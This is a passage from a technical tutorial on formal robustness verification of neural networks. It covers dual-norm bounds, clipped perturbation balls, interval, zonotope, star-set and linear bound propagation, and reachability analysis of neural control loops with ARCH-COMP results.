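The square in the example stays well inside the valid range from 0 to 1. When pixel values are near black or white, clipping to this range removes part of some intervals, and the bounds are no longer symmetric around w·x₀.

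Clipping complicates the calculation only slightly for a box. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lower and upper ends of interval i after clipping. Then w·x is largest when xᵢ is uᵢ for every positive weight and lᵢ for every negative one, and smallest when these choices are reversed. Suppose two pixels have brightness 250/255 and 128/255, the radius is 8/255 and the weights are 2 and −1. The first pixel can fall by 8 levels but rise by only 5, so w·x can fall by 2 × 8 + 8 = 24 levels and rise by 2 × 5 + 8 = 18.

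The dual-norm formula also has a weighted form. Over any box with half-widths d₁, …, dₙ, a linear function varies by up to |w₁|d₁ + … + |wₙ|dₙ either side of its value at the box's centre. Here the half-widths are 6.5 and 8 levels, so this is 21. The centre of the first interval is 1.5 levels below the original pixel, which lowers the function's value at the centre by 3. The function can therefore fall by 24 or rise by 18 from its original value, as before.

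For a clipped ℓ2 ball, treating coordinates separately can give a false bound. Take w = (3, −4) again, with radius 0.1 around the input (0.97, 0.5). The best unclipped change is (0.06, −0.08), but the first coordinate can rise by only 0.03 before reaching 1. Clipping the change to (0.03, −0.08) increases the function by 0.41. But this change is shorter than 0.1, so the second coordinate can fall by about 0.0954 instead of 0.08, which brings the increase to about 0.472. A verifier that used 0.41 as its upper bound on the increase would therefore be unsound. The unclipped bound of 0.5 is safe but slightly too large.

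To find the exact maximum over a clipped ℓ2 ball, a verifier moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight until that coordinate reaches its limit. It raises the common scaling factor until the whole change has length ε or every coordinate with a nonzero weight is at its limit. Finding this factor takes a search or a sort. For ℓ1, the verifier changes the coordinate with the largest weight first and goes on to the next largest when that coordinate reaches its limit.

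Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, treat the reverse problem of finding the smallest change that brings a linear function to zero without leaving the valid range. They note that it has no closed-form solution but is equivalent to a problem with a single unknown. Even for ℓ∞, solving it takes more than one division because the coordinates reach their limits at different radii. Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithms for it run in time proportional to n log n. Clipping raised Croce and colleagues' lower bounds on the distance to an error by 20% on average. They avoid most of the computation by first finding the unclipped distances, which never exceed the clipped ones and can therefore be used to identify clipped problems to skip.

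### The exact robust radius of a linear classifier

Without clipping, the formula settles robustness completely for a linear classifier, in which every class score is a weighted sum plus a constant, sₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ. The score margin of the correct class t over a rival k is also linear, with weights wₜ − wₖ. If the margin at x₀ is mₖ, its minimum over the ball is mₖ − ε‖wₜ − wₖ‖q. This stays positive as long as ε is smaller than

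mₖ / ‖wₜ − wₖ‖q.

The smallest of these values over all rival classes is the exact robust radius. The classifier is robust at any smaller radius, and at this radius a rival class ties with the predicted class at some input. Hein and Andriushchenko's general guarantee is a lower bound on the robust radius for most classifiers, but it equals the robust radius when the classifier is linear.

Consider an input with one rival class, a margin of 1.4 and a weight difference of (3, −4). Its distance to the decision boundary is 1.4/7 = 0.2 in ℓ∞, 1.4/5 = 0.28 in ℓ2 and 1.4/4 = 0.35 in ℓ1. Risse and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with two classes, the radii in any two norms differ by the same factor at every input, which is the ratio of the dual norms of the weight vector w.

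Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the norm, because each has its own factor. Suppose one has the weight difference (3, −4), the other has (5, 0), and both have a margin of 1 at some input. Their ℓ2 radii are both 0.2. The second is more robust in ℓ∞, with a radius of 0.2 against 0.143, but the first is more robust in ℓ1, with a radius of 0.25 against 0.2. Risse and colleagues construct a similar case with a set of points, where one linear classifier does better at every radius in ℓ∞ but the other overtakes it for a range of radii in ℓ2.

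Some of this carries over to ReLU networks, because such a network is linear on each of many flat-sided pieces of the input space. Croce and colleagues use the dual norm to compute the distance from x₀ to the edge of its piece and to the decision boundary of that piece's linear function. If the decision boundary is no farther away than the edge, its distance is the network's exact robust radius. Otherwise the distance to the edge is a guaranteed radius, because the predicted class cannot change before the edge. In normally trained networks, the pieces around inputs are very small, so the guaranteed radius is too. Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to have larger pieces, and on some datasets they obtained the exact radius for as many as 99% of test points.

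### The effect of 3,072 coordinates

For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 entries, the differences between the norms are very large. Take a weight vector that points in a random direction and has Euclidean length 1. Its weights have an average absolute value of about 0.0144, so its ℓ1 norm is about 44, and its largest weight is about 0.07. At a radius of 8/255, the same linear function moves by very different amounts:

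| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Movement at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | about 44 | ±1.39 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | ±0.031 |
| ℓ1 | about 0.07 | ±0.002 |

The factor of 44 depends on the weights. It would be 1 if only one weight were non-zero, and √3072 ≈ 55.4 if all the weights had the same absolute value.

The movement under ℓ∞ is large because thousands of tiny contributions all have the same sign at the worst corner. At a random corner, where every entry moves by ε in a random direction, most contributions cancel and the sum typically moves by only about ε. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves a general result of this kind for linear classifiers. To change the answer with a given small probability, random noise must be larger than the smallest harmful change by a factor of n^(1/p) × ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on that probability. For the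 box and the random weights above, this factor is again 44. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise within a box and still fail at one of its corners.

### Fitting one ball inside another

The nesting of the diamond, disc and square from the first section follows from inequalities between the norms. For any change δ with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖₂.

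The left-hand inequalities imply that a proof for a box of radius ε also holds for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of radius ε. A proof for an ℓ2 ball around the same centre covers the box only if the ball's radius is at least √n × ε, the Euclidean distance from the centre to the box's corners.

For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.4, so the smallest ℓ2 ball containing a box of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 1.74. An ℓ1 ball would need a radius of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4. These balls contain much more than the box. For example, turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour entries by 1 each, a Euclidean change of √3 ≈ 1.73. This is within the ℓ2 ball's radius, although the box limits the change in each entry to about 0.03.

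In 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two images of different classes was 0.27 in ℓ∞, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 130.77 in ℓ1. A box radius of 8/255 is 12% of the first distance, the covering ℓ2 radius is 48% of the second and the covering ℓ1 radius is 74% of the third. Two balls of equal radius overlap once the radius reaches half the distance between their centres, so the covering ℓ1 balls around the closest pair share some images. No classifier can assign both classes to those shared images. A network may be robust on every box of radius 8/255 around the 10,000 images, but covering ℓ1 balls cannot be used to prove it.

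The loss also affects other conversions between norms, such as turning an ℓ2 certificate into one for a box. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) argues that the standard inequalities give no meaningful bounds because they depend on the number of inputs, n. It uses the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii together to bound the radius for every p in between. For a linear classifier, the sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so the ℓ2 radius is at least the square root of the product of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii. This bound does not depend on n. In the example with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii of 0.35 and 0.2, it gives 0.265, close to the true ℓ2 radius of 0.28. The standard inequalities give 0.247 even in two dimensions, and the gap can grow with n.

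Volume gives another comparison. The table shows how much of a cube the balls of the same radius fill:

| Dimensions | Share filled by the ℓ2 ball | Share filled by the ℓ1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

In 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ2 ball's share of the cube's volume is less than 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The covering ball is too large, with 1.57 times the area of the square in two dimensions, about 249 times the volume of the cube in ten, and roughly 10⁹⁶⁶ times in 3,072.

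These figures exaggerate the difference for a verifier, because its bounds depend on how far a region extends in the direction of the weights, not on the region's volume. For the random weights above, the covering ℓ2 ball moves the linear function by ±1.74, only about 25% more than the box's ±1.39. For a function that depends on a single entry, the ball allows about 55 times as much movement as the box. Replacing the box with a ball may therefore loosen the bounds slightly or make them nearly useless, depending on how the network spreads its weights.

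None of this gives a fixed rule for converting a radius in one norm to a radius in another, and Zhou and colleagues regard the choice of an adequate measure as an open problem. Risse and colleagues mention an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 as typical settings for handwritten digits. The ℓ2 ball contains images with one pixel changed by 0.3, which are outside the ℓ∞ box. The corners of the box are at a Euclidean distance of 28 × 0.1 = 2.8, far outside the ball. A proof for one region therefore does not imply a proof for the other, and a certificate at 0.3 in ℓ2 is not three times as strong as one at 0.1 in ℓ∞. Two certificates with the same ε also describe different tasks if their norms differ.

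## Computing the reachable set from a box

The dual-norm formula gives the exact range of one weighted sum over the input region. A network alternates layers of weighted sums with ReLUs, so a verifier has to track a set of values from layer to layer. It starts with the input region, computes a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, uses that set as the input to the second layer, and continues through to the class scores.

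For a box, the exact reachable set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network is linear. The inputs in the box that produce this pattern are those that satisfy certain linear inequalities, so they form a polytope, and a linear function maps a polytope to another polytope. The same argument works for an ℓ1 ball, which is also a polytope, but a Euclidean ball gives curved pieces.

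N ReLUs have up to 2ᴺ patterns, so the list of polytopes can become too long to store. Their union can also be non-convex, meaning that the straight line between two of its points may leave the set. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, point out that a ReLU can turn a convex set into a non-convex one, and that carrying a non-convex set through further layers is inefficient. Most methods therefore compute an over-approximation, and their speed and precision depend largely on the type of set they use.

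### Intervals

Interval bound propagation encloses the outputs of each layer in a box, with one interval per neuron. A box of allowed inputs, clipped or not, is already in this form. Let c be the centre of the current box and r the list of its half-widths. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b, the smallest box that contains all outputs has

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For a single neuron and equal half-widths ε, this is the formula from the previous section, since |W|r is then ε times the ℓ1 norm of the neuron's weights.

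ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the ends of an interval go to the ends of the new interval. If l = c − r and u = c + r, the new box has

centre ½(ReLU(u) + ReLU(l)) and half-widths ½(ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)).

Each linear layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the half-widths, so the whole computation takes about as much compute as running the network on two inputs. This is less than any other method in this section requires, which is why some researchers also use interval bounds during training.

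In the small example, with radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4), the first layer gives x₁ + x₂ between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₁ − x₂ between 0 and 0.4. Neither interval contains a negative number, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output y = h₁ − h₂ then lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. The property to prove is that y stays above 0.5, so the interval computation is inconclusive.

The property is nevertheless true. Since both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, y equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. On the square, x₂ runs from 0.3 to 0.5, so the exact range of y is 0.6 to 1.0.

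### The dependency problem

The interval bound of 0.4 corresponds to h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.4, but no input in the square gives both values. h₁ is 0.8 only at the corner (0.5, 0.3), where h₂ is 0.2, and h₂ is 0.4 only at the corner (0.7, 0.3), where h₁ is 1.0. This error is an example of the dependency problem: both neurons depend on the same two inputs, but the separate intervals don't capture this dependence. Albarghouthi illustrates the problem with a network that computes −x + x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval rules give a range from −1 to 1.

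The error arises because the interval method takes the absolute values of the weights before multiplying the matrices. In the example, the last layer has weights (1, −1). Multiplying them by the first layer's weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (0, 2), the weights of y = 2x₂, because the two contributions of x₁ cancel. The exact half-width of y is therefore 0 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. When the absolute values are taken first, the contributions of x₁ add up, so the product is (2, 2) and the computed half-width is 0.4.

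More layers make this worse. For example, a network might have three linear layers of 100 neurons each, no ReLUs, and weights chosen randomly from 0.1 and −0.1. Each layer multiplies the interval half-widths by 100 × 0.1 = 10, so an input half-width of r becomes 1,000r. The exact half-width of a typical output is only about 8r, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel.

The other norms allow a useful comparison. The previous section gave the first-layer bounds of the example for an ℓ2 disc and an ℓ1 diamond of radius 0.1. Subtracting the intervals as before gives:

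| Region | h₁ | h₂ | Interval bounds on y | Exact range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (square) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| ℓ2 (disc) | 0.859 to 1.141 | 0.059 to 0.341 | 0.517 to 1.083 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| ℓ1 (diamond) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The exact range is the same in all three rows because y = 2x₂ depends on a single input, and each region allows x₂ to move by 0.1. Only the interval error differs. The first layer stretches the plane and turns it by 45 degrees (with a reflection), so the square of inputs becomes a diamond of pairs (h₁, h₂). The smallest box around that diamond has corners that no input reaches, including the one that gives y = 0.4. The ℓ1 diamond becomes an upright square that fills its box, so the intervals give the exact range.

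This result depends on the weights. If the first layer passed x₁ and x₂ on unchanged, the box formed by their intervals would match the ℓ∞ square exactly but would include points outside the ℓ1 diamond. In either case, the shape of the original region matters only at the first layer, because the method uses a box for every layer after that.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + e₁g₁ + … + eₘgₘ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1,

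where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. Each generator stretches the set along one direction, by the same amount forwards and backwards. An ℓ∞ ball has one generator per input coordinate, of length ε and parallel to that coordinate's axis. For a box with unequal sides, the lengths are its half-widths.

A linear layer maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator gᵢ to Wgᵢ, and the result is exact. Kopetzki and Günnemann compute an interval for each neuron by summing the absolute values of the generators' entries for that neuron. The interval extends from the centre by this sum in each direction.

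In the example at radius 0.1, the inputs are x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₂. The first layer gives

x₁ + x₂ = 1.0 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and x₁ − x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂.

Neither sum is ever negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives y = 0.8 + 0.2e₂, because the e₁ terms cancel. So y ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, which is exact and proves the property. The zonotope avoids the dependency problem here because both neurons are written in terms of the same e₁ and e₂.

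Zonotopes lose precision at an unstable neuron, which is a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative. At radius 0.2, the square runs from 0.4 to 0.8 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.6 in x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ is still positive, between 0.6 and 1.4, but z = x₁ − x₂ now runs from −0.2 to 0.6. No zonotope matches the bent graph of ReLU on this range, so the verifier has to enclose the graph in a larger zonotope.

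Albarghouthi describes a standard choice, a parallelogram around the graph. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z. The parallelogram has two vertical sides, at l and u, and two sloping ones with slope λ = u/(u − l). Its vertical height is u(1 − λ). Let η be half this height. The rule replaces ReLU(z) with

λz + η + ηe,

where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. The term λz keeps the neuron's connection to the inputs, and ηe covers the error of the approximation. In the example, λ is 0.75 and η is 0.075, which gives

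h₂ = 0.225 + 0.15e₁ − 0.15e₂ + 0.075e₃

y = 0.775 + 0.05e₁ + 0.35e₂ − 0.075e₃.

The range of y is therefore 0.3 to 1.25. The exact range is 0.4 to 1.2, and intervals give 0.0 to 1.4.

The parallelogram has an area of 0.12, compared with 0.48 for the box that intervals use around the same piece of the graph. However, it does not fit inside that box, because it extends down to −0.15 while the box stops at 0, the lowest value a ReLU can output. Albarghouthi therefore calls the two enclosures incomparable. He adds that zonotopes allow infinitely many other choices and that it is hard to predict which will work best in practice.

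Each unstable neuron also adds a generator. Large networks therefore produce many generators, and tools occasionally remove some to keep the computation fast, which further reduces precision.

Kopetzki and Günnemann reduce the loss at ReLUs by using several zonotopes instead of one. They divide the set according to which neurons are positive and which are negative, then enclose each part in its own zonotope, whose generators keep the original directions but are shortened where possible. On each part, ReLU only sets the negative coordinates to zero, which is exact. The number of parts can double with every unstable neuron, so they also describe a version that caps the number of zonotopes. They also compute zonotopes that lie entirely inside the reachable set. If any point in one of these gives a wrong class the highest score, the network is not robust.

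### Star sets

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use a more flexible description. A star set is the set of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the numbers αᵢ satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

If the only inequalities are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, the star is a zonotope. With other inequalities, it can be any bounded polytope. For an ℓ∞ region, c is the original input, the vᵢ are unit vectors along the axes, and the inequalities are −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε. Clipping only changes some of these limits.

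A linear layer acts on c and the vectors vᵢ, as with a zonotope, and doesn't change the inequalities. Intersecting a star with a half-space, such as z ≥ 0, adds one inequality. These two operations are enough to handle a ReLU exactly. The program splits the star into a part where the neuron's input is at least zero and a part where it is negative. It keeps the first part unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the second.

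At radius 0.2, the example produces two stars. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals 2x₂ and runs from 0.4 to 1.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y equals x₁ + x₂ and runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Their union gives the exact output range, 0.4 to 1.2.

At the end of an exact star computation, the variables αᵢ still refer to the original inputs, so the computation can return every counterexample instead of just one. For example, the claim that y stays above 0.5 is false at radius 0.2. The second star contains no violations, and in the first, y is at most 0.5 exactly when x₂ is at most 0.25. The counterexamples therefore form the strip with x₂ between 0.2 and 0.25, which is one eighth of the square.

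In the worst case, the number of stars doubles at every neuron. Tran and colleagues report that it is usually much smaller in practice, because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole region, but they also offer an approximate version that always keeps a single star. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, it adds a new variable h for the output, with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

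This is the triangle relaxation. The first two inequalities bound the graph of ReLU from below, and the third bounds it from above by the straight line between its end points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains this piece of the graph. In the example its area is 0.06, half that of the parallelogram. The single star gives y between 0.3 and 1.2, so the upper bound is now exact.

The lower bound is still too low because of the triangle's top edge. At the corner (0.4, 0.2), z is 0.2 and h₂ should be 0.2 too, but the triangle allows values up to 0.3. The first ReLU outputs 0.6 there, so the relaxed problem allows y = 0.3 where the real network outputs 0.4.

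Stars require more computation than zonotopes. Finding the range of one neuron takes a sum in a zonotope, but in a star it requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The approximate version also adds one variable and three inequalities for each unstable neuron.

Tran and colleagues tested both versions on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. On average, the exact version was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on a multi-core computer, and the approximate version was 118 times faster without parallel processing. The approximate version also proved many properties that zonotopes were too imprecise to prove. Because Tran and colleagues reimplemented the zonotope method in their own software, this comparison reflects the set representations more than the quality of the original zonotope program.

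### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation also encloses each ReLU between straight lines, but it works backwards from the quantity being bounded, such as a score margin, instead of passing a set forward through the network. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replaces each output by a linear bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear lower bound on the margin, of the kind described in the previous section.

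Song and colleagues use a version from CROWN, a widely used verification method, with these lines for a neuron whose input z lies between l and u:

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative (l ≥ 0) | z | z |
| Never positive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable (l < 0 < u) | λz | λ(z − l) |

The slope λ is again u/(u − l), so the two lines for an unstable neuron are the sloping sides of the zonotope's parallelogram.

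Which line to use depends on the sign of the neuron's weight. For a lower bound on the margin, a neuron with a positive weight needs its lower line, because a smaller output lowers the margin. A neuron with a negative weight needs its upper line. In the example at radius 0.2, y = h₁ − h₂. The first ReLU is stable, so h₁ is x₁ + x₂. The second has weight −1 and is unstable, so its upper line applies: h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting gives

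y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15.

The last step uses the ℓ1 norm, which is dual to the infinity norm. At the box's center, (0.6, 0.4), the right-hand side is 0.7. Its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so within the box of radius 0.2 it can fall by at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 on y. At radius 0.1, both neurons are stable and the substitution gives y = 2x₂, so the bounds are exact.

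To bound y from above, the method uses a single lower line for h₂. The lines λz, z and 0 are all valid lower bounds on ReLU, and they give y ≤ 1.25, y ≤ 1.2 and y ≤ 1.4 respectively. The bound of 1.2 is exact. A star set doesn't require a single line because it keeps both lower sides of the triangle. Some later versions of CROWN, such as α-CROWN, optimise the slopes of these lines to tighten the final bound.

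| Method | Bounds on y at radius 0.1 | Bounds on y at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| Zonotope | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.25 |
| Linear bounds with equal slopes | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.25 |
| Single star | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Exact | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

If y were an ordinary score margin, the network would be robust at radius 0.2, because y stays positive. Interval bounds narrowly fail to prove this because their lower bound is exactly 0, but every other method in the table succeeds. Only the exact computation would prove that y stays above 0.35.

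The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, so the verifier needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Song and colleagues obtain them in the same way, with a separate backward pass for each layer. Loose bounds in an early layer therefore make more neurons look unstable in later layers and widen the gap between the lines for those that are. The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). In the example this is 0.15, but doubling both bounds, from [−0.2, 0.6] to [−0.4, 1.2], would increase it to 0.3.

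### Regions other than boxes

Only the last step of linear bound propagation changes with the norm, provided that the verifier also uses that norm to bound the hidden neurons. The other methods need a type of set that matches the input region, and some lack one.

| Representation | ℓ∞ ball | ℓ1 ball | ℓ2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Exact | Exact range for each first-layer neuron, then a box | Exact range for each first-layer neuron, then a box |
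| Zonotope | Exact | Exact in two dimensions, otherwise needs an enclosure | Needs an enclosure |
| Star set | Exact | Exact | Needs an enclosure |
| Linear bounds | Dual norm is ℓ1 | Dual norm is ℓ∞ | Dual norm is ℓ2 |

In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a tilted square, which two diagonal generators produce exactly. In three dimensions, it is an octahedron, which is not a zonotope because every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its own centre and the octahedron's triangular faces are not. A star set can describe the ball in any dimension. Writing out the ball directly takes 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each combination of signs, but n extra variables tᵢ reduce this to 2n + 1: −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each coordinate, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε.

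A Euclidean ball has a curved surface, so it is neither a polytope nor a zonotope. The simplest way to handle it is to enclose it in the ℓ∞ box of the same radius and verify the box. This is sound, but in high dimensions the box is much larger than the ball, as the previous section showed.

Gregory Bonaert and colleagues avoided this loss with the multi-norm zonotope, which they introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification for Transformers* (2021). They wanted to verify transformers, the type of network used in language models, against small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words. A multi-norm zonotope is the set of all points

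c + Aφ + Be, where ‖φ‖p ≤ 1 and every entry of e lies between −1 and 1.

A and B are matrices. The variables in e are those of an ordinary zonotope, each with its own interval. The variables in φ share one limit, measured in the p-norm. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε has p = 2, with c equal to the original input, A equal to ε times the identity matrix, and no e variables at first. Linear layers act on c, A and B, and the result is exact. An unstable ReLU follows the parallelogram rule and adds its new variable to e. The range of coordinate k is

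cₖ ± (‖Aₖ‖q + ‖Bₖ‖₁),

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the k-th rows of the matrices and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. This is the dual-norm formula applied to each group of variables separately.

Take the example with an ℓ2 disc of radius 0.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.2 + 0.2φ₁ − 0.2φ₂, which ranges from −0.083 to 0.483, so the second ReLU is unstable. The parallelogram rule then gives

y = 0.794 + 0.029φ₁ + 0.371φ₂ − 0.035e.

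The vector of the two φ weights has a Euclidean length of 0.372, so the lower bound is 0.794 − 0.372 − 0.035 = 0.387. The exact minimum over the disc is 0.4, at (0.6, 0.2). Enclosing the disc in a box first would lower the bound to 0.3. Linear bound propagation with the ℓ2 norm also gives 0.387 here, because it uses the same two lines.

### When the output becomes the next input

In a control system, a network's output affects its next input. For example, a vehicle controller reads the vehicle's position and speed and chooses an action, which changes the position and speed it reads next. A safety claim about such a system covers many steps, so the verifier uses the set of states it computes for one step as the input region for the next.

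Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a simple approach that some earlier work followed. It first computes the range of possible actions, then assumes that any of them could occur in any state. This is the dependency problem again. Suppose a vehicle's position x changes to x + a at each step, and the controller chooses a = −½ReLU(x). For positive x, every step halves the position. Starting from an interval of 0.8 to 1.2, the exact and computed sets are:

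| Step | Exact positions | Positions with state and action bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.7 |

The vehicle approaches zero, but the computed interval widens at every step. Everett and colleagues avoid this by bounding the action with linear functions of the state. They substitute these bounds into the equation of motion, then find the largest and smallest next state. In the example, the next state becomes x − ½x = ½x, which gives the exact interval.

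The method accepts any ℓp ball or a polytope as the starting set, but its output is always a box or a polytope whose sides face in directions chosen beforehand. The Euclidean norm can therefore describe only the starting set. Fitting a new box at every step also adds error, even if the bounds for a single step are exact.

This error occurs on its own in a system with two state variables where each step changes (p, q) to ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2). These are the sums from the example network, scaled so that distances stay the same. Two steps return every state to where it started, so a square of half-width 0.1 ends up as the same square. After one step, the exact set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. The next step widens that box by √2 again. If the verifier fits a new box after each step, the half-width is 0.2 after two steps, 3.2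 after ten and 102.4 after twenty. A zonotope would have no error in this system, because every step is linear.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, define the wrapping effect as the accumulation of such enclosure errors from layer to layer. In a control loop, the errors also accumulate from step to step. Very large networks are still too deep for current verifiers to propagate a set through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to verify properties of individual layers in language models for all rewordings of a sentence. They therefore constructed a new set at each layer from the values that altered inputs produced there. A proof for such a set may not cover everything that the original input region can produce at that layer.

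### Partitioning the box

The wrapping effect depends strongly on the size of the input set, so a common remedy is to divide the initial box into smaller boxes, verify each one separately and combine the results. In the system with two state variables, dividing the square into 16 smaller squares reduces the computed half-width after two steps from 0.2 to 0.125 (the exact value is 0.1). Each small box grows by the same factor as the large one but starts at a quarter of its width.

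That remedy takes a lot of computation if the errors grow over many steps. To keep the half-width at 0.2 after twenty steps of the same system, a verifier would need more than a million squares. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting every side in half produces 64 boxes for six inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

It also matters which sides the verifier cuts. In the example network at radius 0.1, intervals gave a lower bound of 0.4 on y. Cutting the square into three strips by x₁ raises the bound to 0.533, which proves that y stays above 0.5. Cutting by x₂ leaves it at 0.4, however thin the strips are. Although y = 2x₂ doesn't depend on x₁, the interval error comes from two contributions of x₁ that should cancel, and only a narrower range of x₁ reduces it.

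Liang and colleagues also reduce the work, by examining only the boundary of the box. If a network is continuous and has a continuous inverse, it maps the boundary of the input set to the boundary of the output set. If the safe set has no holes and contains the whole output boundary, it must also contain everything inside that boundary. The verifier can therefore check the 2n faces of a box with n inputs instead of its interior. Ordinary networks usually don't have an inverse, so Liang and colleagues look for parts of the box where the network behaves as if it had one, and leave those parts out of the computation.

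### Control loops in current practice

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, shows how current tools combine these methods. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems with neural network controllers. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the networks had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. Nearly all of the starting regions were single boxes, some with equal sides and others with unequal sides, and in several problems some state variables started at a single value.

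The tools use different sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, an extension of zonotopes that can have curved and non-convex shapes. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and combines them with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the error, to describe how the physical system moves. The fourth tool, immrax, combines linear bounds with intervals or polytopes. It treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed times, so its results are not directly comparable. For the other three, the amount of partitioning varied widely:

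| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | Proved in 9 s | 12 boxes, 3 s | 240 boxes, 66 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | Recursive splitting, 412 s | 640 boxes, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, controller trained for robustness | Proved in 2 s | 25 boxes, 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | Proved in 33 s | 1,024 boxes, 58 minutes | Not proved |

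Sasaki and colleagues say that the competition is not meant to rank the tools, and the times also depend on the tools' different programming languages and settings. The two robot controllers are the same size and start from the same box, so the difference between their rows comes from how the networks were trained. On the quadrotor problem, JuliaReach succeeded only after its users shrank the starting box to a hundredth of its width in each of the six variables that can vary.

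Frequent control steps are particularly difficult to handle. One problem requires a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart for ten seconds, with a new action every 0.02 seconds, so the network runs 500 times. CORA proved the property only for a box with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed to solve the problem because such frequent control steps make the computed sets too large.

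No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem. Simulated flights appeared stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property with half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The growth of CORA's set suggests that accumulated enclosure error also contributes.

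## Exact answers: solvers, splitting and computational difficulty

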